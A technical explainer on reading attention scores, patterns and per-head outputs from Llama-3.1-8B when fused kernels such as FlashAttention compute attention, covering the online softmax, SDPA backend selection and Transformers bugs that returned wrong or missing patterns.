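# Reading attention patterns and per-head outputs when a model runs fused attention kernels

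## The values inside an attention layer and what a hook can read

A transformer keeps a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice, once from a multi-layer perceptron that processes each position separately and once from attention, which brings in information from other positions. Attention has several heads, and each head gives every token a set of weights over the tokens it may draw on. These weights form the head's attention pattern, a grid with a row for each query token (which receives information) and a column for each key token (which supplies it).

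Researchers who study the internals of language models often look at attention patterns. A plain implementation computes the pattern as an ordinary tensor, an array of numbers, which a researcher can easily read with a hook, a function that the framework calls with a component's input or output. But models now usually run attention in a fused kernel, one GPU program that does several steps of the computation and keeps the intermediate values on the chip. The pattern is never written to the GPU's main memory, so a hook can't read it. Recovering it requires knowing what the layer computes and in what order.

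### One layer, step by step

The example throughout is Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights that Meta released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) lists 32 layers, a model width of 4,096, 32 attention heads and 8 key-value heads. Each head is 128 numbers wide (4,096 divided by 32), which matches the figure in a configuration file on Hugging Face, the main public repository of models.

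Take a prompt of n tokens. The attention layer receives x, a normalized copy of the residual stream with n rows and 4,096 columns. For each query head h, counted from 0 to 31, and the key-value head g that it uses, the layer computes:

```
Q   = x W_Q                          n × 4096, read as 32 heads of n × 128
K   = x W_K                          n × 1024, read as  8 heads of n × 128
V   = x W_V                          n × 1024, read as  8 heads of n × 128
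S_h = rot(Q_h) rot(K_g)ᵀ / √128 + M  n × n      attention scores
P_h = softmax(S_h), row by row       n × n      attention pattern
z_h = P_h V_g                        n × 128    head output
out = [z_0 | z_1 | … | z_31] W_O     n × 4096   added to the residual stream
```

The real tensors have an extra first axis for the prompts in a batch, and libraries differ on whether the head axis comes before or after the token axis.

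The first three lines multiply x by learned matrices to get queries, keys and values. Hugging Face's Transformers library does this in three separate multiplications. vLLM, an engine for serving models to many users, does one joint multiplication and splits the result into three. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but a hook on the joint multiplication receives a single tensor, 6,144 wide for this model, that the user has to split.

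The function "rot" is rotary position encoding, which the layer applies to queries and keys, but not values, to make the scores depend on token order. It treats the 128 numbers of a query or key as 64 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair i, counted from 0, rotates by 500,000^(−i/64) radians per token, so the first pairs rotate quickly and the last ones very slowly. (Llama 3.1 slows the slowest pairs by a further factor of 8 to handle long inputs.) After rotation, the dot product of a query and a key depends on their contents and the distance between the two tokens, but not on the tokens' absolute positions in the prompt.

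Multiplying by W_Q gives a raw query, which the model changes further before using it in the score. Rebuilding the scores by hand from the raw queries and keys therefore gives a grid that has the right shape and may well look plausible, but doesn't account for position.

Next the layer divides each dot product by √128, about 11.3, and adds the mask M. The mask is 0 where the key token is the query token itself or an earlier one, and minus infinity where it comes later, because a language model may not look ahead. "Attention scores" will always mean S, with scale and mask already in it. The softmax then turns each row of scores into weights:

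```
P_ij = exp(S_ij) / Σ_k exp(S_ik)
```

Every row sums to 1, and the masked entries become exactly 0. Because of the division, a token's weight can fall while its own score stays the same, if another token's score in the row rises.

Row i of the head output z_h is the average of the value vectors, weighted by row i of the pattern. The layer concatenates the 32 head outputs into a matrix 4,096 columns wide, where head h fills columns 128h to 128h + 127. The output projection W_O then maps that matrix back into the residual stream. Each head's contribution to the stream, called its per-head result, is z_h multiplied by rows 128h to 128h + 127 of W_O. The layer's output is the sum of the 32 per-head results.

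The description above applies when the model processes a whole prompt in one pass. When the model generates text token by token, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, so x has a single row and each head's pattern is one row of weights rather than a square matrix.

### Four query heads to each key head

The 8 key-value heads come from grouped-query attention, which divides the query heads into groups and has each group share one key head and one value head. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) proposed this design to speed up text generation, which is slowed by the need to load the keys and values of all earlier tokens from memory at every step. On T5-XXL, a Google model, 8 groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score over seven datasets fell from 47.2 to 47.1. A single key-value head for all the query heads cut the time to 0.24 seconds,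 but the score fell to 46.6.

In Llama-3.1-8B, each group has four query heads, and query head h uses key-value head g = ⌊h/4⌋. Query heads 0 to 3 share key-value head 0, 4 to 7 share head 1, and so on up to 28 to 31, which share head 7. The four query heads in a group have different queries, so the layer has 32 distinct attention patterns, not 8.

The plain attention code in Transformers repeats each key head four times in a row before it multiplies. Code that instead repeats the whole block of eight heads four times pairs query head h with key head h mod 8, which is the wrong key head for 28 of the 32 query heads. The resulting tensor has the same shape, so the code raises no error.

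### What researchers do with scores, patterns and head outputs

Two recent pieces of work from Anthropic show why someone might want each of these values.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses attention scores to study why a head attends where it does. Rotation aside, a score is a bilinear function of two residual-stream vectors, one at the query token and one at the key token. Suppose each vector can be written as a sum of features, which are directions found by a separately trained network that people can often label. The score is then a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature, plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. The largest terms are the candidate explanation.

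One of their prompts mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The heads responsible seemed to attend to names, particularly those of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the key side of a selected 3 to 10% of heads. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead, which is decent causal evidence for this interpretation, at least on this prompt. The method also calculates how much of one feature's influence on another each head carries, using the attention weight and the head's value and output matrices. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not directly explain the attention pattern, because the keys compete in the softmax.

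*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool that shows what a head does across a large body of text rather than on one chosen prompt. The tool needs attention patterns for a whole dataset, which an offline script computes in advance. One early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, already known for measuring the width of a line of text, turned out to attend in three unrelated ways: from one newline to an earlier one, from the later piece of a long word to the first piece, and from the last three digits of a year to the leading 1.

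Another head was harder to interpret. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, its attention weight from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", was 0.87. The weight fell to 0.08 when the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia. An earlier head had written Zambia-related features into the residual stream at "a", and the later head was responding to them. The pattern and the tokens alone don't show this, so per-head contributions, such as what the earlier head wrote at "a", matter too.

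A large attention weight does not by itself show a large effect on the output. In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) removed the part of each attention matrix in the language model BERT that cancels to zero when multiplied by the value vectors. This also removed much of the prominent weight on the separator token.

### What a hook sees

Most of this work happens in PyTorch, which builds a model as a tree of modules. Each layer of the model contains an attention module, which in turn contains a linear module for each projection. Every module has a forward method that computes its output from its input. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, the framework calls a forward hook each time forward has computed an output, and passes it the module, the input and the output. A hook can read the output or replace it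 by returning a different value.

A hook can read only a module's inputs and outputs, not the local variables inside forward or the calls it makes to ordinary functions. In the sample code in PyTorch's *Module*, for example, forward applies a module called conv1, then the function F.relu, then a module called conv2, then F.relu again. A hook can be attached to conv1 or conv2 but not to F.relu, because F.relu is a function. The result of the first F.relu is still readable because it is the input to conv2. If forward applied two functions in a row, a hook could not read the value between them.

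Llama's attention module in Transformers has the same structure. The query, key, value and output projections are modules (q_proj, k_proj, v_proj and o_proj). Everything between the first three and o_proj happens in functions, one for the rotation and another for attention. The conference slides *transformers write once run everywhere* show the line that calls the attention function, which passes in the queries, keys and values and assigns the results to two local variables, attn_output and attn_weights. The head outputs z are readable for the same reason as the first F.relu above. They go straight into o_proj, side by side in one tensor, so a hook on o_proj can read them from its input.

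By default, PyTorch gives a hook only the module's positional arguments, but Transformers passes the attention module its input by keyword. A hook on that module therefore receives an empty input unless the user registers it with `with_kwargs=True`. The same tensor is also the input to `q_proj`, where a hook can read it without that option.

### Out of a hook's reach, or never in memory

So a hook may fail to return a value for two reasons. The value may exist as a tensor in GPU memory but between two module boundaries, or the tensor may never have existed. The two failures look alike from the outside, and people waste a good deal of effort by mistaking one for the other.

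A hook can't read the scores under either eager or fused attention, but for different reasons. Eager attention computes the matrix products and the softmax as separate steps, so the scores exist as an ordinary tensor. A hook can't read it because it is a local variable inside a function, and the code soon reuses its name for the pattern. Under a fused kernel, the full score tensor never exists. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that basic attention writes out the full matrix, while optimized versions rearrange the computation to reduce memory traffic. FlashAttention, the best-known fused kernel, computes the scores in small blocks on the chip and discards each block after use.

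For Llama-3.1-8B in Transformers, the values sort out as follows:

| Value | With eager attention | With a fused kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values before rotation | Readable: outputs of q_proj, k_proj, v_proj | Readable, same place |
| Queries and keys after rotation | In memory, out of a hook's reach | In memory, out of a hook's reach |
| Attention scores S | In memory briefly, out of a hook's reach | Never in memory |
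| Attention pattern P | Readable: the attention module returns it | Never in memory |
| Head outputs z | Readable: input of o_proj | Readable, same place |
| Per-head results | Never in memory | Never in memory |
| Layer output | Readable: output of o_proj | Readable, same place |

If a value is computed but a hook can't reach it, one can replace the function that handles the value with a copy that also saves it, or use a library that gives access to it. Neither method has to change the model's arithmetic. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* documents a library that wraps a Hugging Face model and provides named hook points for the attention scores and pattern. nnsight, another library for reading and changing values during a run, can reach individual operations inside a forward method.

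A hook can't read a value that was never in memory, so a hook on the attention pattern has nothing to read if the fused kernel never forms the pattern. Other code has to compute the pattern, either in place of the fused kernel or in addition to it. This takes extra memory and time and may change the numerical results slightly.

To check whether a model is using eager attention or a fused kernel, one can pause a debugger inside the attention module's forward method, just after the call to the attention function, and print `attn_weights`. The variable holds a tensor of shape (batch, 32, n, n) under eager attention and None under a fused kernel, whatever hook is used.

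Eager attention does not make the per-head results available. The multiplication by W_O sums the contributions of all 32 heads, so the separate terms do not exist as tensors in either column of the table. They can still be computed from z, which is in the input of o_proj, and W_O, which is a readable model weight.

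## How fused kernels compute attention without storing the scores

Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, published the algorithm from which most fused attention kernels now descend. They compare it with the standard implementation, which runs three separate steps:

```
1. read Q and K, compute S = Q Kᵀ,        write S
2. read S,       compute P = softmax(S),  write P
3. read P and V, compute z = P V,         write z
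```

The formula for S leaves out the scale and the mask, as formulas in papers often do. Every read and write here goes to the GPU's main memory. Eager attention works in much the same way.

### Why the traffic costs so much

A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. The A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, has 40 to 80 GB of main memory with a bandwidth of 1.5 to 2 TB per second. Each of its 108 processors has 192 KB of on-chip memory, and the total bandwidth of this memory across all the processors is about 19 TB per second. Matrix multiplication does a lot of arithmetic on each number it loads, so memory bandwidth has little effect on its speed. The softmax does very little arithmetic per number, so its speed depends almost entirely on memory bandwidth.

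The scores and the pattern are also the largest tensors in the layer. For n tokens, a head's query matrix has n × 128 entries and its score matrix has n × n, so at 8,192 tokens the scores are 64 times as large as the queries. Standard attention writes both to memory and reads them back, and separate steps for masking or dropout add more reads and writes.

Dao and colleagues timed both methods on attention in GPT-2 medium with 1,024 tokens, counting the forward pass and the backward pass (which computes gradients for training). FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic but moved 4.4 GB instead of 40.3 GB, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. This speedup despite the extra arithmetic is strong evidence that memory traffic was the bottleneck. When they increased the size of the blocks that the kernel loads, memory traffic and run time both fell, up to a block size of about 256, where other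 factors limited the speed.

The extra memory FlashAttention needs grows only linearly with the sequence length n. Its memory traffic still grows with n², but is smaller than standard attention's by a factor of roughly M/d², where M is the size of the on-chip memory and d is the width of a head.

To get these savings, a kernel has to do all three steps on one small block of keys before it loads the next. The softmax makes this awkward because each weight is an exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials across the whole row, and the kernel can't compute that sum until it has processed every key.

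### The online softmax

The online softmax avoids this problem. It relies on the fact that subtracting the same constant from every score in a row leaves the weights unchanged, because the constant cancels in the division. Implementations normally subtract the row's largest score, since the exponential of a large number overflows (in 32-bit arithmetic, for inputs above about 88.7).

A kernel that reads keys in blocks can't compute the largest score until it has read them all, so it subtracts the largest score so far and corrects its results whenever it finds a larger one. If the maximum rises from m to m′, every earlier exponential must be multiplied by the same factor, exp(m − m′), so the kernel can correct its running totals without going back to the individual terms.

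For each query, the kernel keeps the running maximum m, the running sum of exponentials ℓ, and a partial output o, which is as wide as a value vector. They start at minus infinity, zero and zero. For each block of keys, or tile, the kernel computes:

```
m′ = max(m, largest score in the tile)
a  = exp(m − m′)
ℓ′ = a ℓ + Σ_j exp(S_j − m′)
o′ = a o + Σ_j exp(S_j − m′) v_j
```

where j runs over the keys in the tile. After the last tile it computes:

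```
z = o / ℓ
L = m + log ℓ
```

L is the log-sum-exp. Since ℓ is the sum of exp(S_j − m) over all keys, m cancels and L equals the logarithm of Σ exp(S_j). Any weight then follows from its own score and its row's L:

```
P_ij = exp(S_ij − L_i)
```

Each head has one L per query, so a layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 × n of them. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) introduced this form of the algorithm, which divides once at the end and stores L as its only statistic.

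Two details in the papers can mislead anyone who reimplements this. The appendix of the 2022 paper uses L for the plain sum of exponentials, without the logarithm. The FlashAttention-2 paper has a stray inverse in its formula for correcting the partial output, so the formula multiplies o by exp(m′ − m) instead of exp(m − m′). The FlashAttention-3 paper repeats the error. *Block Sparse Flash Attention* (Ohayon, Lamprecht and colleagues, 2025) gives pseudocode with the correct factor.

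### One query worked through

Suppose one query has scores 2, 1, 3 and 0, and the kernel reads two keys at a time. For simplicity, each value vector is a single number: 10, 20, 30 and 40.

| | Tile one (scores 2, 1) | Tile two (scores 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Running maximum m | 2 | 3 |
| Correction a | 0 (no earlier tile) | exp(2 − 3) = 0.368 |
| Exponentials in this tile | 1 and 0.368 | 1 and 0.0498 |
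| Running sum ℓ | 1.368 | 0.368 × 1.368 + 1.0498 = 1.553 |
| Partial output o | 10 + 0.368 × 20 = 17.36 | 0.368 × 17.36 + 30 + 0.0498 × 40 = 38.38 |

The head output is 38.38 / 1.553 = 24.71, and L is 3 + log 1.553 = 3.440. The four weights are exp(2 − 3.440) = 0.237, exp(1 − 3.440) = 0.087, exp(3 − 3.440) = 0.644 and exp(0 − 3.440) = 0.032. They sum to 1, and averaging the four values with these weights gives 24.71 again. (With the misprinted factor the output would be about 51, which is larger than any of the values and so can't be their average.)

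The kernel never computes those four weights. After tile one it holds the exponentials 1 and 0.368, and dividing them by the sum so far would give 0.731 and 0.269. Those would be the right weights if the prompt ended there, but the final ones are 0.237 and 0.087. The kernel multiplies the exponentials by the values, adds the result to o and reuses the space that held them. By the time the sum is final, only the second tile's exponentials can still be on the chip. The first tile's contribution is now part of 38.38 and cannot be separated out.

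So the kernel never computes the normalised row of attention weights during the forward pass, even on the chip. This is true even when the prompt fits in one tile, because the kernel divides the partial output by ℓ rather than the exponentials.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Sparse Attention for Video Generation Acceleration via Growing Sparsity and Reduced Search* when they tried to measure how much weight each block of keys receives. Earlier work had used the L from a previous step of the video model, but that L was slightly out of date, so the block weights no longer summed to 1. Dai and colleagues changed the kernel to save one log-sum-exp per query and key block, and normalised these after the pass, once the final L was available.

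Real tiles typically cover 64 or 128 queries by 64 or 128 keys. With a causal mask, the kernel skips every tile in which all the keys come after all the queries, so it never computes the scores in those tiles. For a long prompt, this skips about half the tiles and makes the kernel 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, according to Dao.

### The backward pass rebuilds the weights

Training uses the pattern P again in the backward pass, because the gradients for the queries, keys and values all depend on it. Standard attention keeps P in memory from the forward pass. FlashAttention keeps only z and the softmax statistics (m and ℓ in the 2022 version, L since FlashAttention-2).

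In the backward pass, the kernel loads a tile of queries and a tile of keys, multiplies them to recompute the scores S, and computes exp(S − L). Because L is already final, the results are true attention weights. The kernel uses them to compute the gradients, then discards them. A training run therefore forms the normalised pattern on the chip, one tile at a time, but never writes it out.

This recomputation accounts for the extra arithmetic in the GPT-2 measurement. Given Q, K and L, any tile of the pattern can be computed without the others, so selected weights can be recovered outside the kernel.

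### What later versions changed

Most changes in later versions of FlashAttention are meant to improve speed, but some also affect rounding and which statistics the kernel saves. None of these versions writes the scores or the attention pattern to main memory.

The 2022 version divides the output by the running sum after every tile. Dao removed those divisions because arithmetic outside matrix multiplication is much slower. The A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit matrix multiplication but only 19.5 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Removing the divisions doesn't change the result in exact arithmetic, and it leaves fewer rounding steps.

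*FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) rewrote the kernel for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, including the H100. The new kernel computes the scores of the next tile while the softmax of the current one is still running, so the chip holds more scores at once, but only z and L reach main memory. With 16-bit inputs, its numerical error matched that of FlashAttention-2 and was lower than that of the standard implementation, because it keeps the intermediate softmax values in 32 bits. Eager attention is therefore not an exact reference that the fused kernel approximates.

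FlashAttention-3 also has an 8-bit mode, in which the kernel multiplies rounded copies of the queries and keys. Scores recomputed from the original 16-bit tensors will therefore differ somewhat from those the kernel used. Shah and colleagues report that this mode's error on inputs with outliers is 2.6 times lower than a simpler 8-bit method's, but that comparison doesn't directly measure the gap between 8-bit and 16-bit attention.

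*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, preprint, March 2026) describes a version for Blackwell, the GPU generation after Hopper. On Blackwell's B200, each processor can do 8,192 matrix-multiplication operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials. For a tile of 128 queries by 128 keys with heads 128 wide, the exponentials take 1,024 cycles, as long as the matrix multiplications. *FlashAttention-4* changes the softmax in two ways to relieve this bottleneck.

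One is to compute 10 to 25% of the exponentials in each row with a cubic polynomial, on the hardware normally used for ordinary arithmetic. The polynomial's largest relative error is about 8.8 × 10⁻⁵, about 600 times that of the hardware exponential. But the kernel then rounds the exponentials to BF16, the 16-bit format of most model weights, which alone introduces errors of up to 3.9 × 10⁻³. After rounding, the two methods agree to within one BF16 step on 99% of inputs. The effect on L is also small. If every term in the sum has a relative error of at most 8.8 × 10⁻⁵, so does the sum, and L shifts by less than 0.0001.

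The other change is to skip correcting the partial output when the maximum rises only a little. The kernel keeps subtracting the old maximum until the new one would change the scale by more than a factor of 256. In the worked example, the maximum rises from 2 to 3, which would change the scale by a factor of only 2.7, so the kernel can keep m = 2. The second tile's exponentials are then exp(1) = 2.718 and exp(−2) = 0.135, the running sum is 4.221, and L is 2 + log 4.221 = 3.440, the same as before.

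The final results agree in exact arithmetic, but the values on the chip are 2.718 and 0.135 instead of 1 and 0.0498. Their rounding can also differ, and can even depend on neighbouring queries, because the kernel handles rows in groups of 32 and corrects the whole group if any row needs it.

FlashAttention-4 keeps both the scores and the exponentials in tensor memory, a 256 KB on-chip store next to each processor's matrix-multiplication units. PyTorch cannot access this memory.

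Version 4 is in use but not yet finished. Guessous (2026), in *Flash Attention 4*, lists a new beta almost every week, most recently 4.0.0b32 on 23 September 2026. In June, Dao-AILab's *flash-attention fa4-v4.0.0.beta17* listed v2.8.3.post1 as the project's latest stable release. Users of Blackwell GPUs can't stay on version 3 because Blackwell no longer has the matrix-multiplication instruction it relies on, as PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* explains. FlexAttention, PyTorch's interface for custom forms of attention, can already run on version 4. Colfax Research's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* reports that this is 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast as the older implementation on workloads limited by arithmetic.

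Other groups have since built kernels that depart further from the original algorithm. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, subtract a fixed number from the scores in unmasked attention instead of a running maximum, and save the reciprocal of the softmax denominator for the backward pass. Code written to read L would need to convert that reciprocal. According to *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026), several follow-ups to FlashAttention-4 do the matrix multiplications in 8 bits or fewer.

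Some fused kernels also skip part of the computation. The kernel from Ohayon and colleagues computes every unmasked score but skips a block of values when its highest score falls below a threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B, this made a set of long-document tasks up to 1.13 times as fast, with a 1.1% drop in accuracy. A skipped block contributes nothing to z or to L, so its effective weights are exactly zero. A pattern recomputed from the queries and keys alone would show small positive weights there, so it would differ slightly from what the model computed.

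### How SDPA chooses a kernel

Many users never call FlashAttention directly. They load a model in Transformers, which by default calls PyTorch's scaled_dot_product_attention function (SDPA), which in turn selects a kernel. PyTorch's source code lists four backends for it:

- FLASH_ATTENTION runs a FlashAttention kernel.
- EFFICIENT_ATTENTION, the memory-efficient backend, is another tiled kernel, which accepts a wider range of inputs and GPUs.
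- CUDNN_ATTENTION runs the attention kernel in cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library.
- MATH does the matrix products and the softmax as separate operations, much like eager attention.

For SDPA, PyTorch tries the enabled backends in priority order and uses the first one that can handle the inputs. Hugging Face describes this as automatically selecting the fastest function on NVIDIA GPUs. The priority order has changed between releases. The math backend is the fallback because it accepts nearly everything.

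Whether a backend can handle the inputs depends on factors such as the number format, head width, GPU and mask. FlashAttention does not support 32-bit inputs, so it cannot be used with a model loaded in 32 bits. The flash backend has also accepted only a flag for causal masking, not an arbitrary mask tensor. For a single prompt, Transformers can usually set the flag and omit the mask. For a batch of prompts of different lengths, it has to pass a mask that hides the padding, and SDPA then switches to another backend. Someone who runs the same prompt alone and in a padded batch may therefore be comparing two different kernels without realising it.

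One can choose the backend by wrapping the call in the context manager `sdpa_kernel` and naming the backend there. If that backend can't handle the inputs, PyTorch raises an error instead of using another, so this is also a simple way to test whether a kernel is available for a given input.

However, naming the flash backend doesn't fully determine which kernel runs. The default is FlashAttention-2, but PyTorch's current documentation lists functions for registering and activating other FlashAttention implementations for that backend. If the user has switched, current_flash_attention_impl returns the name of the active implementation.

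### Why the math backend doesn't help a hook

A module hook can't read the attention pattern even if you force the math backend. This backend does compute the pattern as a tensor in GPU memory, but the tensor stays inside the SDPA function, which returns only the head outputs. Transformers' wrapper around SDPA therefore returns None in place of the weights, whichever backend ran.

PyTorch has a lower-level function, `_scaled_dot_product_attention_math`, that returns the weights along with the output. The leading underscore marks it as private, so it may change without notice, and a model won't call it unless someone rewrites the attention function. For most purposes, eager attention is the better way to get the same tensor.

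### What each interface returns

SDPA returns only the head outputs, even when the kernel it calls also computes L. PyTorch's flash backend writes L on every call, while the memory-efficient and cuDNN backends write it only when a gradient will be needed. FlexAttention returns L if the caller asks for it, but it does not return the weights.

The flash-attn package, which contains the FlashAttention kernels, can return more, but its output is easier to misread. In version 2, setting the `return_attn_probs` argument to True makes its functions also return L and a tensor that is supposed to hold the attention probabilities. The documentation says the option is meant for testing and warns that the probabilities may not have the right scaling. This is because an exponential written out during the online softmax pass is relative to the maximum so far, which a later tile may raise, and has not yet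 been divided by the final sum.

Despite its name, the option in the version 2 code fills in the probabilities only when dropout is switched on, and it marks the dropped entries with a minus sign. Dropout sets random weights to zero during training, so researchers don't normally want to study a run that uses it. With dropout at zero, as in ordinary inference, the useful extra output is L, which is reliable.

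Version 3 returns L through a keyword argument. For version 4, the usage example in Dao-AILab's *Flash Attention CUTE (CUDA Template Engine) implementation* assigns a single result, the output. The interface is still changing between betas, so the installed version's signature is worth checking before relying on L.

### What is left after a fused call

For the plain forward pass of a model like Llama-3.1-8B, with any of the tiled kernels above, the values end up as follows:

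| Value | After the call | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values before rotation | In memory | Outputs of the projections |
| Queries and keys after rotation | In memory | Inputs to the attention function; during generation the cache also keeps the rotated keys |
| Head outputs z | In memory | Output of the attention function, and input of o_proj |
| Log-sum-exp L | Sometimes in memory | Returned by FlexAttention and flash-attn on request, but not by SDPA |
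| Running maximum and running sum | Gone | On the chip during the pass, then combined into L |
| Attention scores S | Gone | On the chip one tile at a time; never computed for fully masked tiles |
| Attention pattern P | Never formed | The backward pass rebuilds it on the chip, tile by tile |

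## Switching the model to eager attention

The most direct way to recover the attention pattern is to switch the model from its fused kernel to eager attention, which takes one argument in Transformers. But the library's handling of requests for attention patterns has changed, and some past versions returned wrong patterns, or none, without an error message.

### The eager function, line by line

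The Llama code in Transformers has a short function called `eager_attention_forward`. For Llama-3.1-8B, it receives the rotated queries for 32 heads and the rotated keys and values for 8. With shortened names, and with the size of each tensor for one prompt, it does this:

```
k = repeat_kv(key, 4)                    32 × n × 128
v = repeat_kv(value, 4)                  32 × n × 128
w = query @ k.transpose(2, 3)            32 × n × n
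w = w * scaling                          scaling = 1/√128
w = w + mask                             attention scores S
w = softmax(w, dim=-1, dtype=float32)    attention pattern P
w = w.to(query.dtype)                    back to 16 bits
w = dropout(w)                           no effect outside training
out = w @ v                              head outputs z
return out.transpose(1, 2), w
```

The first two lines repeat the shared key and value heads, and the next two compute the scaled dot products. In a BF16 model, each of these steps rounds its result to BF16, so the scores have only two or three significant digits when they reach the softmax.

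The mask is a tensor of floating-point numbers that the function adds to the scores. For a hidden key, Transformers normally uses the most negative number the format can hold, instead of the minus infinity in the formula for S. In an ordinary row, a hidden key's weight is still exactly 0. But padding tokens at the start of a left-padded prompt have no key they may attend to. With minus infinity, their weights would be 0 divided by 0. With a finite number, all their scores are equal, so the weights are uniform, even over later tokens. These rows are meaningless, and any average should exclude them.

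The softmax converts the scores to 32 bits before it takes exponentials, and the next line of code rounds the weights back to the format of the queries. As a result, a row of the pattern may not sum to exactly 1. If a token attends equally to three tokens, BF16 stores each weight as 0.33398 and the row sums to 1.002.

`from_pretrained` loads a model in evaluation mode, where dropout does nothing. In training mode, the model returns the attention weights after dropout, which sets some to zero and scales up the rest.

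The function returns the head outputs and the pattern. The attention module returns the pattern as its second output, where a hook can read it. Other models add steps, such as a cap on the scores or an extra "sink" term in the softmax, so it's worth reading the function in the model's own file.

### Selecting eager attention

A user can choose eager attention when loading the model, or switch a model that is already in memory:

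```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B", attn_implementation="eager")

model.set_attn_implementation("eager")    # on a loaded model
```

A multimodal model can use different attention backends for its parts. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the dictionary `{"text_config": "eager"}` gives the language part eager attention and leaves the image part on its default, SDPA. A single string sets the same backend for every part.

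Each backend needs the mask in its own format. The library's mask functions look up the active backend in the model's configuration, so the usual mask changes format when the user switches backends, but a mask supplied by the user does not. SDPA accepts a four-dimensional mask of True and False values, whereas eager attention adds the mask to the scores. True counts as 1 and False as 0, so a boolean mask raises the allowed scores by 1 and hides nothing. A token that should be hidden gets about 37% of the weight of an allowed token with the same score. PyTorch raises no error, and the attention rows still sum to 1.

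Printing the model doesn't show which backend is active. Older versions had a separate class for each backend, such as `LlamaSdpaAttention`, but in the newer design one class serves every backend and looks up the attention function by name. In the forum question *Issue with LlamaSdpaAttention Not Being Utilized*, a user of version 4.48.3 saw `LlamaAttention` in the printout and concluded that the model was not using SDPA. The name of the active backend is in `model.config._attn_implementation`.

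A model may already be using eager attention. If a model has no SDPA version, the library falls back to eager attention, but it raises an error if the user asked for SDPA by name. This rule goes back to Hugging Face's *Fix SDPA dispatch & make SDPA CI compatible with torch<2.1.1* (2023).

### What output_attentions=True does

Once eager attention is on, the simplest way to collect the patterns is to ask for them in the call:

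```python
out = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True)
P = out.attentions[12][0, 5]    # layer 12, first prompt, head 5
```

`out.attentions` has one tensor per layer, each of shape (batch, 32, n, n). When the model generates text, it returns one such set of tensors per generated token. With the usual cache, the first set covers the whole prompt, and each later set has a single row per head.

The effect of requesting attention weights from a model that uses SDPA has changed over time. According to the 2024 documentation text in Hugging Face's *Add support for sdpa*, the model would issue a warning and fall back to eager attention. The fallback applied per call, so a model could use SDPA on one call and eager attention on the next. It didn't work everywhere, as Hugging Face's *Issues* lists a report from 23 May 2024 that a layer of ViT, an image model, had to be in eager mode to return attention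 weights.

Version 5, released in January 2026, has no such fallback for models like Llama. Each model class declares which outputs the library can record. Hugging Face's *model output tracing* explains that, for attention patterns, a hook takes the second output of each attention module. Under SDPA that output is None, so the call still runs to the end, but `out.attentions` contains no patterns.

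In recent versions of the library, setting the same flag in the model's configuration (`model.config.output_attentions = True`) raises an error if the model uses SDPA.

A missing output is easy to overlook. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a field that the model did not return reads as None, and disappears when code treats the output as a tuple. Older analysis code often takes the patterns from `outputs[-1]`. If the attentions field is None, that expression returns whichever field now comes last, which may be the hidden states. It's safer to use the field's name and check its contents:

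```python
A = out.attentions
assert A and A[0] is not None, "no attention patterns returned"
```

This catches a None, an empty tuple and a tuple filled with None.

Some features depend on attention patterns even though this isn't obvious. In *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a user who wanted word-level timestamps from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, found that the timestamp option switched on `output_attentions`, and so seemed to work only with eager attention. The `head_mask` argument, which switches off chosen heads in some models, fails less noticeably. According to Hugging Face's documentation for the translation model mBART, every backend except eager ignores it.

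Until February 2026, collecting outputs from several threads at once could also give wrong results. The library collected outputs by replacing the forward methods of the relevant modules during each call and restoring them afterwards, so two threads running the same model at once interfered with each other's replacements. Cyrilvallez (2026), in *Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*, describes the collected outputs in that case as "fully random", and a test script showed memory use growing without limit. The fix installs permanent hooks the first time someone requests an output and keeps each thread's results separate. The maintainers did not add the fix to version 4, so a server running that version should avoid collecting patterns from several threads at once.

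Collecting the patterns adds little time when the model already uses eager attention. On a Llama 3 8B model with two prompts of 56 tokens, Cyrilvallez measured 33.3 milliseconds per pass without collection and 34.1 with it. But those prompts were very short, so the patterns were small.

### A missing mask in Llama

The per-call fallback led to the most serious of these bugs. In May 2024, the library merged Hugging Face's *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* (pull request 30652).

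The bug came from a shortcut that is harmless under SDPA. When there is no padding, the model omits the mask tensor and sets the causal flag instead. The model made this choice before running the layers. With `output_attentions=True`, each layer then fell back to eager attention, which has no causal flag and adds a mask only if it receives one. The layers therefore ran without a mask, and every token could attend to later tokens.

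Requesting the attention weights changed what the model computed, even on the simplest kind of input, a single prompt without padding. The returned pattern accurately recorded the layer's computation, but that computation was wrong, as were the head outputs and everything downstream of them, including the model's predictions.

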